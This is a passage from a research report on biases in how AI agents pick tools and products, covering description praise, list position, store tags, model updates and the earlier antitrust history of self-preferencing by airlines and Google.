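In the tests described so far, the two tools could do the same job, so the user might lose nothing whichever one the agent chose. Wang also tested praised tools with limits that made them unsuitable. In one trial, the user wanted a forecast for Nairobi and the praised tool covered only the United States. In another, the user needed to email 120 people and the praised tool allowed only three recipients per message.

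Neither GPT-5.4 model ever picked a tool with the wrong coverage or language, with or without praise. But praise made both more likely to pick a tool whose numerical limit was too small. GPT-5.4-nano's rate rose from 16% to 51% across four kinds of task, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0% to 21% on the two of those it was tested on. The next table includes two more kinds of task from the held-back set.

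| What the user needs | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of its rival | GPT-5.4-nano's wrong picks, without → with praise | GPT-5.4-mini's wrong picks, without → with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% | Not tested |
| Find 15 sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| Run code for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
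| Invite 40 people | 5 attendees | 100 attendees | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| Email 120 people | 3 recipients | 500 recipients | 0% → 20% | Not tested |
| Analyze 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

The file-size case had the most errors. The user had a 300 MB file, and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Even without praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked the 5 MB tool in half the trials. With praise, it did so in 80%. The model has to take the units into account to choose correctly, because comparing only the numbers would make the 5 MB limit seem larger.

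Wang suggests that models struggle when they have to convert units or when a tool falls only slightly short, as with five search results for a task that needs 15. Models made fewer errors with the email and data-analysis limits, which are in the same units as the request and fall far short of it. But six kinds of task are too few to establish the cause, and Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data. The praised descriptions in this part of the study were also longer than the competing ones, so length may have contributed.

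The clean result for coverage doesn't extend to every model. In the exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the sales-heavy tool in 18% of trials when that tool had the wrong coverage. When the tool had a small numeric limit instead, Sonnet picked it in 28% of trials, compared with 75 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. That limit was milder, five search results instead of ten when the user wanted broad coverage, so choosing the smaller tool wouldn't necessarily have failed the user.

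Praise made GPT-5.4-nano only about 3 points more likely to choose a tool that requested access to unnecessary personal data, and it had no effect on GPT-5.4-mini. But the request stated that the task needed no personal data, which made the right choice easier. The email request mentioned 120 subscribers without pointing out that a recipient limit would matter. Tests of agents for harmful choices should leave out such hints, since users seldom supply them.

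### What praise is worth to a provider

Wang uses a simple model to explain why providers would praise their tools even if everyone would be better off without it. Suppose two providers offer identical tools, and praise multiplies the odds that the agent picks a tool by κ. If neither praises its tool, each gets half the calls. If both do, each still gets half, but both have paid for the copywriting. A provider that stops while its rival continues gets a share of only:

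1 / (κ + 1)

For GPT-5.4-nano, κ is about 23, so the provider that stops would fall from 50% of the calls to about 4%, losing 92% of its fair share of the traffic. Praise is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 92% of what that fair share earns. In general, the limit is (κ − 1) / (κ + 1) of those earnings, which is 82% for GPT-5.4-mini, where κ is about 10. Adding a few adjectives costs almost nothing, so each provider has a reason to do it whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves both worse off.

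The exact figures are less reliable than the conclusion that the incentive exists. For GPT-5.4-nano, κ was about 5 when the praised tool came first and 130 when it came second, so no single number can describe the effect of praise. The analysis also assumes that the tools are identical and that providers care only about traffic, but a provider that attracts requests its tool can't handle may lose customers later.

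### Which parts of a listing matter

Agents choose one real tool over another for reasons other than praise. To try to explain the preferences they had found, Blankenstein and colleagues measured seven features of their 50 tools. Two were measures of how similar the listing's wording was to users' requests. The others were the tool's age, the length of its name and description, its number of parameters, how easy the text was to read, and how many promotional words the text had.

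The paper reports that the best predictor of a tool's share of picks was how closely its description matched the request. For the description of the specific function, the correlation between similarity and share of picks was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The pattern is less consistent for the description of the whole service, where Gemini's correlation was slightly negative. Of the 21 correlations the paper lists for these three models, only two pass the usual test of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one.

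A regression that used all seven features to predict how often a model picks each tool explained between 14% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 39% (ToolLLaMA) of the variation. With 50 tools, seven meaningless features would explain about 14% on average (7 divided by 49), because a regression can fit some of the noise. The GPT-4.1 mini result is therefore no evidence that these features drive that model's choices. Random forests, a more flexible method, often predicted worse than guessing the average.

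Promotional words had correlations of only about 0.1 in this analysis, which is compatible with Wang's 43-point result. Wang changed only the praise in a listing, while the 50 real tools differed in many ways at once. With so few tools, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. A weak correlation in a directory is therefore poor evidence that a seller can't gain by adding praise.

Blankenstein and colleagues got clearer evidence by replacing tools' names, descriptions or parameter text with random characters. They then measured how far the choices of Gemini and GPT-3.5 moved from their original distribution. Scrambling every description and its parameter text moved 45% of Gemini's picks on average. Scrambling only the description of the most popular tool in each group moved 42%. Changing names alone had smaller and less predictable effects, and changing parameter text alone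 had the smallest.

Some of that movement is sensible. If one description out of five is gibberish, an agent has good reason to avoid that tool. Swapping two readable descriptions is a fairer test, since the tools can do the same job. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group shifted 34% of Gemini's picks. In one group, the two tools' popularity rankings also switched. In another, the least popular tool gained a little, and the picks of tools whose descriptions hadn't changed shifted too. In a third, almost nothing changed. A better description can therefore make a tool the most popular in its group, but testers can't assume it will do so in every group.

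Scrambling the descriptions and parameter text to remove their meaning moved both models' choices further from equal shares. If the descriptions were the whole cause of the bias, the choices should have become more even. The models still favored some tools when the listings contained very little information, which Blankenstein and colleagues attribute to "residual, non-obvious priors".

### Preferences learned in training

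Models may favor these tools because they appeared in the training data. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool from the provider API Ninjas. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the text as blog posts, how-to guides, release notes and similar documents. Each document mentioned the tool often and repeated its description.

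Before this training, Qwen picked the tool in 0.6% of runs. That rose to 12.2% after a third of the training but only to 12.8% by the end, so further repetition of a provider's material had little effect. The training reduced the tool's disadvantage, but Qwen still picked it less often than the 20% expected from an agent with no preference among five tools.

The experiment shows that exposure in training can change a model's choices, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's bias comes from that exposure. Blankenstein and colleagues compared the trained model with the original model, rather than with a copy trained on unrelated text, so some of the change could come from extra training of any kind. They also tested only one small model and one tool. Real training data contains far more text and is much less concentrated on one provider.

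*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measured default preferences by taking away the tool list. The researchers asked six open models to name a tool ten times for each of 300 requests. On average, the most common answer made up 61 to 78% of the ten, depending on the model. The larger model in each of the three families repeated itself more than the smaller one. A provider whose tool has the name a model usually produces may start with an advantage, though that name might be a generic one that belongs to no particular company. This test is an easy way to find out which names a model usually produces.

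### When one pick leads to the next

A provider that loses one call to an agent's bias in a short test may lose many in a long conversation. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* introduced a benchmark called TBMT to measure this. Its main finding was that agents tend to reuse the tools they have already picked, even when other exchanges come in between. This reuse sometimes led an agent to call the wrong tool for a later request. If list order determined the first choice, shuffling the list for the next request may not remove its effect.

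Reusing a tool can also be good judgment. An agent that has just got a correct forecast from one weather service has better evidence about that service than about its rivals. To distinguish good judgment from habit, a test has to make the familiar tool a bad choice. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changes which group of tools is reliable more than once during a run and records whether the agent moves to the new group. It also tests a prompt meant to correct the habit, but some models kept the habit despite it.

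### Differences between models

Larger models did better in some of these tests. Blankenstein and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters and found less bias in the larger ones, with bias falling markedly at 32 billion. In Wang's tests, praise misled GPT-5.4-mini about numeric limits less often than it misled the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. But position had the same 72-point effect on both models when the listings were identical, and praise increased how often they chose a tool by almost the same amount. A more capable model may be better at finding the right tool when there is one, but still have no good way to choose between two equally good ones.

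Newer models aren't reliably less biased. In BiasBusters, GPT-4.1 mini had a bias score of 0.377, higher than the older GPT-3.5's 0.328. Most of the models in that study favored the same providers, so if one model passes over a provider, others probably will too.

The settings an application's developer controls have some effect on tool choice. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 2 reduced GPT-3.5's average bias from about 0.35 to 0.285. Rewording the general instructions sometimes changed which tools it favored but didn't make its choices fair. A developer who edits those instructions for another reason could therefore shift business from one provider to another without noticing.

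These differences limit how far the published figures apply to a new model. The models in BiasBusters are now old, and Wang's preregistered experiments covered two small models that chose between two tools at a time. Li and colleagues' results from October 2026 confirm that order still matters, though their test also used short lists. For an agent built on a newer model, two inexpensive tests would cover the largest effects reported so far. One shows the agent identical listings in both orders, and the other shows it the same listing with and without praise, again in both orders. A third test should pair a praised tool whose numeric limit is too low for the task with a plainly described tool that can do it. This test should include limits in different units and limits that fall only slightly short, since those cases produced the most wrong picks.

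## Testing what sways an agent that shops

Two office lamps usually differ in price, reviews and place on the page all at the same time, so a tester has to vary these features independently over many shopping trips to measure how much each one sways an agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* does this with its mock store, ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator).

The store stocks eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings for each. The agent gets a screenshot of the eight listings for one kind of product, in two rows of four, and puts one in the cart. The user hasn't given any requirements, so the agent's instructions are to choose something that would suit a typical person. The store has no product pages, so the screenshot contains all the product information the agent gets.

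For each kind of product, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, changed the ratings and review counts, and multiplied each price by a random factor (between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time). They also put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag (the store's endorsement) on another, and a low-stock warning on one more. Because tags and positions were assigned at random, product quality can't explain their effects. The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2025, so the results are old, but the method works for any model that can read a web page.

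### How much each feature counts

The researchers analyzed the picks with a *conditional logit model*, which economists use to work out what shoppers value from what they buy. It gives every product a score, the sum of points for its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus some points for whatever stays the same throughout, such as the brand. The share of picks that goes to product j is then:

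share of j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k)

The sum covers all eight products on the page. Fitting the model means finding the points, or coefficients, that best reproduce the agent's picks.

GPT-4.1's position coefficients are 1.045 for the top row and 0 for the bottom row. The column coefficients, from left to right, are 1.122, 0.019, −0.013 and 0. If all eight products are identical, the top-left one scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and exp(2.167) is about 8.73. The bottom-right one scores 0, and exp(0) is 1. The exponentials for all eight positions add up to 23.36. GPT-4.1 should then pick the top-left product about 37% of the time (8.73 / 23.36) and the bottom-right one about 4% (1 / 23.36), while an agent that ignores position would pick each 12.5% of the time.

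The same calculation for all three models gives these shares, in percent:

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

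All three models favor the top row, but they differ in which columns they favor. GPT-4.1 chooses the top-left corner most often, while Claude chooses it slightly less often than it would if every position got an equal share. Claude has no single dominant position, but its choices are slightly further from equal shares overall than GPT-4.1's, with a total variation distance of 0.28 compared with 0.26 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Gemini. A tester who checks only whether an agent favors the first product would miss most of Claude's bias.

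These shares are predictions for a page of identical products, and they rely on the model's assumptions. One is that effects add up, so a tag is worth the same number of points in every position. Another is that a new product takes picks from all the others in proportion to their shares, though in practice a second, nearly identical stapler would probably take most of its picks from the first. A tester can check the predictions by running the agent on a page of eight identical products.

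### Tags, ratings and prices

The coefficients also show how much a tag or a better rating helps a product. The next table starts with a product that the agent picks 10% of the time and gives its new share, in percent, after one change. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with screenshots and once with a plain-text list like one a store might supply through an API.

| Change | Claude, screenshot | Claude, text | GPT-4.1, screenshot | GPT-4.1, text | Gemini, screenshot | Gemini, text |
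|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3 | 58.4 | 19.9 | 55.6 | 42.6 | 72.7 |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 16.4 |

A "Sponsored" tag makes agents pick a product less often, but a good position can more than make up for it. GPT-4.1's coefficients for the screenshot version imply that a sponsored product in the top-left corner of a page of otherwise identical products would still get about 32% of the picks. An advertiser who pays for that corner would therefore be picked far more often than an untagged rival at the bottom right. The penalty was much larger for GPT-4.1 in the text version, perhaps because the tag is easier to notice there. Gemini's penalty in that version could be due to chance, since the researchers did fewer runs with Gemini.

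The "Overall Pick" tag had the largest effect of the three in most of these tests. Trusting it is reasonable if the store awards it for quality. The experiment assigned the tag at random, so it carried no information, but the agent could not know that. The result measures how much influence a store gains by deciding which products get the tag.

Position mattered in the text version too, so the bias doesn't come only from how models read images. When the products were identical, Claude picked the first on the list about 30% of the time and the last about 4%. GPT-4.1 picked the first 27% of the time and the last 9%. Gemini picked the third most often.

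Dividing an effect's coefficient by the price coefficient lets us express the effect as a price change. With GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row adds 1.045 points, and raising its price subtracts 1.612 points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the price. The two cancel out when the seller multiplies the price by exp(1.045 / 1.612), or 1.91. Moving to the top row therefore offsets a 91% price increase with GPT-4.1, 113% with Claude and 17% with Gemini.

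The two larger figures are extrapolations. The random price changes doubled a price only about once in 100 times, so there is little evidence of how an agent would respond if a lamp cost twice as much.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure in money how much a sentence sways an agent's choice. They show the agent two matched products, such as headphones with the same price and rating, and add a sentence to one of them, such as "Only a few left in stock." They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the agent picks it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's *price-equivalent*. They ran 113,472 trials across seven models.

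This method can separate effects that look the same in an ordinary test. Six of the sales cues won at least 95% of picks when the prices were equal, so counting picks alone would have made them seem equally strong. Their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 product. One of the highest premiums came from stating the same fact in two ways, with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other. At equal prices, this difference in wording swayed fewer picks than the low-stock sentence did.

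A price-equivalent can be misleading. A strong position effect can hide the effect of wording, as in Wang's tests of tool descriptions. If an agent always picks the first product, every sentence has a price-equivalent of zero. If price has little effect on a model's choices, every effective sentence has a high price-equivalent. Buecheler and colleagues therefore measure each model's price sensitivity separately and advise against ranking models by a single score.

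The products on offer also matter. For GPT-4.1, ACES puts the value of an "Overall Pick" tag at 65% of the product's price, three times the highest figure in that 1.6% to 21.4% range. The studies used different cues and models, but another likely reason is that a price gap affects the choice more when two products are otherwise the same.

### Rewriting a product's title

Sellers usually can't move their products up the page for free, but they can rewrite the product titles. In another ACES experiment, the researchers recorded 200 shopping trips for each kind of product and chose one product at random. They showed GPT-4.1 the page, that product's features and every product's share of sales, and asked it to write a better title without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trips with only the title changed.

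The new title raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the shopper, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini. Most of the increase came from six of the 24 combinations of product type and model, where the title added between 9 and 24 points. It made no significant difference in the other 18. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24.

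One of the large gains went to a desk pad from the brand Aothia. The old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned near the end that the pad was waterproof. The new one began with "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". The pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 as the shopper and 5.3 points with Claude, while the 2-point rise with Gemini could be due to chance. A seller who tests a new title on only one agent may therefore badly misjudge its effect on another.

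The new Aothia title is arguably clearer than the old one, and a shopper who wants a waterproof pad benefits from seeing "waterproof" sooner. But GPT-4.1 recommended the word "Large" only "if true" and then used it in all three titles it suggested. To learn whether a new title informs the agent or merely attracts it, a tester should have someone check every added word against the product's specifications. The tester should also see whether the gain disappears when a rival puts the same facts in its own title.

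### Missing the better product

ACES also has pages on which one product is slightly cheaper or better rated than seven otherwise identical ones. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 64% of trials, GPT-4o in 26%, GPT-4.1 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. When the discount was 10%, GPT-4.1 missed it in about 1% of trials. When the rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 missed the difference in 15% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 29%, compared with 7% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a newer model can be better at one comparison and worse at another.

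The models' explanations for their wrong picks fell into three groups. In some, the model treated all the products as identical. In others, it named the best product and then chose a different one without giving a reason. In the rest, it explained the difference away, for example by calling the lower price a display error or preferring the "standard" price. Sharper screenshots might help when an agent misreads the page, but they won't help when it reads the price correctly and rejects it. A model's explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its choice, so a tester should confirm the diagnosis by changing the page and running the test again.

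Failure rates also need to be read alongside what each failure costs the user. An agent that misses a 1% discount on a $30 lamp loses its user 30 cents. Falling for a fake bargain can cost much more, and models still did so in late 2026. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs. Only Claude Opus never bought it, and the average would be a poor guide to any single model.

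ACES puts all the relevant facts in front of the agent. In a real store, an agent may have to open a page or call a tool to learn the size of a package, and it can choose badly if it doesn't. Suppose one bag of coffee costs $8 for 250 grams and another $12 for 500 grams. The first costs $3.20 per 100 grams and the second $2.40, so an agent that checks only the prices will choose the wrong bag for a user who wants the best value by weight.

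Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a simulated store called Tool-Lab to test for this. The agent has to request each fact about a product separately, so the researchers can see what it looked up as well as what it bought. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the results for eight models choosing coffee. The table shows how often the models picked the lowest price by weight.

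| Goal | Free to look up details | $10 for each detail |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price by weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and there was a charge, the models often skipped the package weight. They also tended to skip the cents, which Tool-Lab listed separately from the dollars. When the researchers repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field, models still sometimes skipped the weight.

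The drop to 29% is partly reasonable. If the $10 were real money, spending it to save a dollar on coffee would be foolish, and a user with a vague goal might not care about the price by weight. The 83% figure is more informative, because there the user had asked for the lowest price by weight and the models still missed it about one time in six. The $10 charge is artificial, but an agent with a limit on time or tool calls faces a similar trade-off. Testers should log which facts an agent looked up before each purchase, because a wrong pick made with complete information needs a different fix from one made without knowing the package size.

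### When offers arrive one at a time

An agent that asks several businesses for offers also has to decide when to stop waiting. To study such markets, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated one at Microsoft with agents on both sides. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. It searches a directory, sends messages to the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer gains only if the purchase meets every requirement:

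gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The agent is told to maximize this gain.

The agents strongly favored whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times in the mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time.

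If agents have habits like these, a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by cutting its prices. But accepting the first offer can be reasonable if that offer meets every requirement at a fair price, since waiting may gain the customer very little. To test whether an agent is being impatient or sensible, a tester can make the second offer clearly better, vary how long it takes to arrive, and see whether the agent ever waits for it.

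The order of the search results mattered much less in this market. When three identical businesses appeared in the results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. This seems to conflict with ACES, where GPT-4.1 strongly preferred one corner of the page, possibly because an agent in Magentic Marketplace can contact several businesses before it chooses. Its choice may then depend on how quickly they reply rather than on their position in the list. A test that covers only the search page would not detect an effect of reply speed.

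When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

### Separating errors from preferences

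Whether a pick is an error depends on what the user asked for. A $30 watch is a mistake if the user set a $25 limit, but may be fine if they only asked for a good watch. ACES tests whether agents follow clear instructions by showing them pages where only one product fits the stated budget, color or brand. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors on these pages, while Claude Sonnet 4 picked the wrong color in 3.8% of trials.

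The researchers also tested whether a stated preference changes how the agent weighs everything else. They told the models that the user was price sensitive and instructed them to ignore position. The effect of price then grew more than threefold for Claude and Gemini and nearly sixfold for GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" tag, which had a strong effect before, now had almost none on Claude or GPT-4.1. An agent should respond to a user's preferences this way, and the result suggests that the tag mattered so much partly because the agent had little else to base its choice on.

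Position bias was harder to remove. Under this prompt, the coefficients still imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left of eight identical products about 26% of the time. When the prompt told the model to ignore position but didn't mention price, the figure fell only from 37.5% to 35%. Claude didn't change significantly either, and Gemini's preference for the top row shrank but remained. In the text version, GPT-4.1's preference for the first product disappeared when the prompt mentioned price, so giving a model a clear goal may reduce position bias more than telling it to ignore position.

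*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares shopping agents with human shoppers using ABxLab, software that alters web pages before an agent sees them. The project's page at the MIT Media Lab lists 17 agents and more than 80,000 experiments. Product order shifted people's choices by 4 percentage points, ratings shifted them by 5, prices by 9.4 and persuasive messages by 9.9. Some effects on agents exceeded 90 points.

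An agent that responds to price or ratings more strongly than people do may still be choosing well. When ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick favored the cheaper product by 93 points, which may be what its user would want. The 81-point preference o4-mini showed for higher-rated products is more questionable, since some users would accept a slightly lower rating to save money. In ACES, by contrast, a 1% price increase reduced a product's sales by about 1.6 to 2.2%, broadly in line with estimates for human shoppers. Whether an agent looks oversensitive to price therefore depends partly on how much the products differ in other ways.

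Brand preferences are the hardest to judge, because a familiar brand may be popular for good reasons. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) look for preferences that stay the same when the user's needs change. They define nine types of user, such as people who are on a budget or care most about the environment, and have GPT-4o write questions that each type might ask about topics such as airlines or running shoes. They put more than 2,000 of these questions to Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models and record the top five recommendations in each answer. GPT-4o extracts the names five times, and a majority vote settles any differences.

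Gemini and GPT markedly favored American brands and places. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was more balanced but also had detectable preferences. These patterns held across the types of user, so they are harder to explain as responses to what each user wanted. They could still reflect real differences between companies, since an airline that is both cheap and punctual can suit users with different priorities. English-language training data could also be a cause. The audit measures which names a model suggests from memory, so it is most relevant when an agent searches for brands it already knows. It doesn't establish that the agent would choose an American product from a page with full details of its rivals.

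Agents can share some preferences and still disagree about a particular purchase. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness watch purchases, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose it in about 25%. Some stapler brands got no sales. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) covers newer tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company. When one agent chose a product, at least one other agent also chose it 73% of the time, although specific customer needs changed some of the choices. That percentage tends to rise with the number of agents compared, so it is a poor measure of how alike any two of them are.

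### After a model update

A shopping agent's preferences can change when its model is updated, even if the store stays the same. While the ACES researchers were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers repeated part of their experiment with the same products. The preview version had slightly preferred the bottom row. Its coefficients imply that the top row would get about 48% of the picks if the products were identical. With the official version, the top row's share rose to 64%.

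The update also changed which products sold best. A Sunmory lamp replaced a Torchstar lamp as the most popular office lamp, and Angel Soft replaced Cottonelle as the most popular toilet paper. The shares of a Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each fell by about 25 percentage points. Their makers had done nothing wrong and could not have learned from the page why their sales had fallen.

A new version name gives testers a reason to rerun an experiment, but a model's behavior can also change under the same name. The researchers also repeated their main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown significantly, from about 59% of picks to 66%.

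## How self-preferencing was proved in search engines and marketplaces

A platform may list its own product first because the product is the best one available or because the platform is favoring itself, which competition lawyers call *self-preferencing*. Regulators and economists spent decades trying to prove or disprove self-preferencing before AI agents existed, first in airline reservations and later in search engines and online marketplaces.

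### Airline reservation systems

In the 1970s, American Airlines and United Airlines began putting their reservation terminals in travel agencies. American's Sabre system and United's Apollo system listed flights from many airlines, but each put its owner's flights ahead of rivals' flights that could suit the traveler just as well. Travel agents booked most flights from the first screen, so rivals lost sales when their flights appeared on a later one.

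The bias was easy to prove because the owners had written it into their ranking formulas. American's president, Robert Crandall, didn't deny it. He argued that American had built the system to get preferential display and the sales it brought. The argument had some merit, since the airlines had paid for the computers and travel agents got a useful service.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, rejected the argument. Its 1984 rules banned the systems from using an airline's identity to order flights in their main displays. The systems had to apply the same criteria to every airline and disclose those criteria to anyone who asked. The rules lasted until 2004, by which time the US airlines had sold the systems.

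Banning a ranking system from using an airline's identity doesn't prevent all favoritism. An airline that owns the system can choose criteria that apply to every airline but suit its own schedule. For example, a heavy penalty for changing airlines during a trip helps an airline with a large network. To catch this, an investigator has to compare the results as well as read the rules.

### Comparing search engines

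Google doesn't publish its ranking formula, so researchers looked for bias in its results. In 2011, Benjamin Edelman and Benjamin Lockwood ran 32 searches on several search engines and counted the links to each company's own services. If Google's services ranked high only because they were good, other search engines should have ranked them high too. But Google's unpaid results linked to Google's services more than three times as often as the other engines' results did.

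Edelman and Lockwood also found that, for some searches, a rival's link got more clicks than the search engine's own link above it. Higher links normally attract more clicks, so this suggests that users preferred the rival and that the search engine had ranked its own service too high.

A gap between search engines can also come from honest disagreement about relevance or from an unusual choice of searches. In research that Google helped to fund, Joshua Wright used a larger sample and found that Google linked to its own content when its rivals didn't in fewer than one search in ten. Bing did this for Microsoft's content more often. The apparent rate of bias therefore depends on which searches a researcher picks. Wright's result is also a reason not to treat a competitor with its own services as neutral.

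The method works best when researchers know whose content to look for. Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) point out that search biases between websites that Google doesn't own are harder to detect.

### Google's boxes for flights and local businesses

A search engine can also promote its own service by giving it a special box on the page. *Design of Search Engine Services* (Edelman and Lai, 2016) measured the effect of Google's flight-search box with a natural experiment, in which similar searches returned different results. Prominent placement of the flight service increased clicks on paid listings by more than half and reduced clicks on unpaid listings by about the same number. An early draft, *Google's Exclusive Flight Search OneBox*, estimated that the box raised the click rate on ads by 85% and lowered the rate on unpaid results by 65%.

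The experiment is good evidence that the box moved clicks to links that earned Google money, but not that travelers ended up with worse flights, because a traveler who finds a fare in the box doesn't need to visit another website.

For local searches, such as restaurants and hotels, Google filled a box on its results page with its own content. Michael Luca, Tim Wu and colleagues tested whether users would prefer a version that drew on reviews from across the web, using the sites that Google's own unpaid ranking had placed highest. They randomly showed people one version or the other, and people were about 40% more likely to click in the box when it drew on the whole web.

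The alternative came from Google's own ranking, so Google couldn't easily object that the researchers had used a poor measure of relevance. However, Yelp, a review site that competes with Google, took part in the research, and the test subjects clicked on screenshots instead of running their own searches.

### The Google Shopping case

The best-documented case concerns comparison shopping services, which compare offers from online stores but don't sell anything themselves. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own service in 13 European countries. Google lost its first appeal almost entirely in 2021 and its final appeal in 2024.

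The European Commission objected to Google combining two practices. Google displayed its own shopping results in boxes with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary blue links, which Google's ranking algorithms, including one called Panda, tended to push down. Google's own service was exempt from these demotions. According to *Antitrust* (2017), the Commission's press release on the decision, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four.

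To show that this mattered, the Commission had to separate the effect of position from the effect of relevance. The top unpaid result got about 35% of clicks and the first result on page two got about 1%, but the top result might also have been the most relevant. The Commission therefore relied on evidence that the first result lost about half its clicks when it was moved to third place.

The Commission then examined changes in traffic. The General Court, which heard the first appeal, reviewed figures for 361 rival services. In the United Kingdom, their traffic from Google's results pages fell from about 25 million clicks a month in 2008 to about 5 million in 2016, while traffic to Google's own service rose from zero to about 350 million. Google objected that the 350 million included clicks on shopping ads that led straight to stores. The court accepted the figure because it considered the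 ads part of Google's shopping service.

Traffic to rivals fell in some countries but was roughly stable in Italy and the Netherlands. In Denmark and Poland, it fell only when the Commission left out one large local service. The link with Google's algorithms was clearer for individual websites. At most of the services the Commission examined in detail, traffic rose and fell with the site's visibility in Google's results, and both declined over time. The German site idealo.de was an exception, and Google had never applied Panda to it.

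The Commission found that mobile apps and direct visits couldn't make up for the traffic rivals lost from Google's unpaid results. Those results usually supplied between 20% and more than 80% of all traffic to 13 services that gave the Commission data. The Commission also found that text ads on Google cost at least twice as much as the work needed to appear in unpaid results.

### Google's defense in court

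Google argued that it held all results to the same standard of relevance, so the placement of its boxes was justified. The General Court replied that a rival could never appear in a box, however relevant its results were. The Commission therefore only had to prove that Google positioned and displayed its own results under different conditions from its rivals' results, not that Google's results were worse.

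Google's own evidence also weakened this argument. The company told the court that it didn't know how rival services ranked their products and lacked the data they received from stores. The court concluded that Google couldn't have compared their specialized results with its own on criteria such as price and stock.

Google also offered three tests of whether the boxes had taken traffic from rivals:

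- It compared countries that had the boxes with similar countries that didn't or that got them later, such as the United Kingdom with Ireland and Germany with Austria. Traffic to rivals followed broadly similar trends in each pair.
- Microsoft had removed similar product results from Bing for one group of users, at the Commission's request. This barely affected traffic to comparison services.
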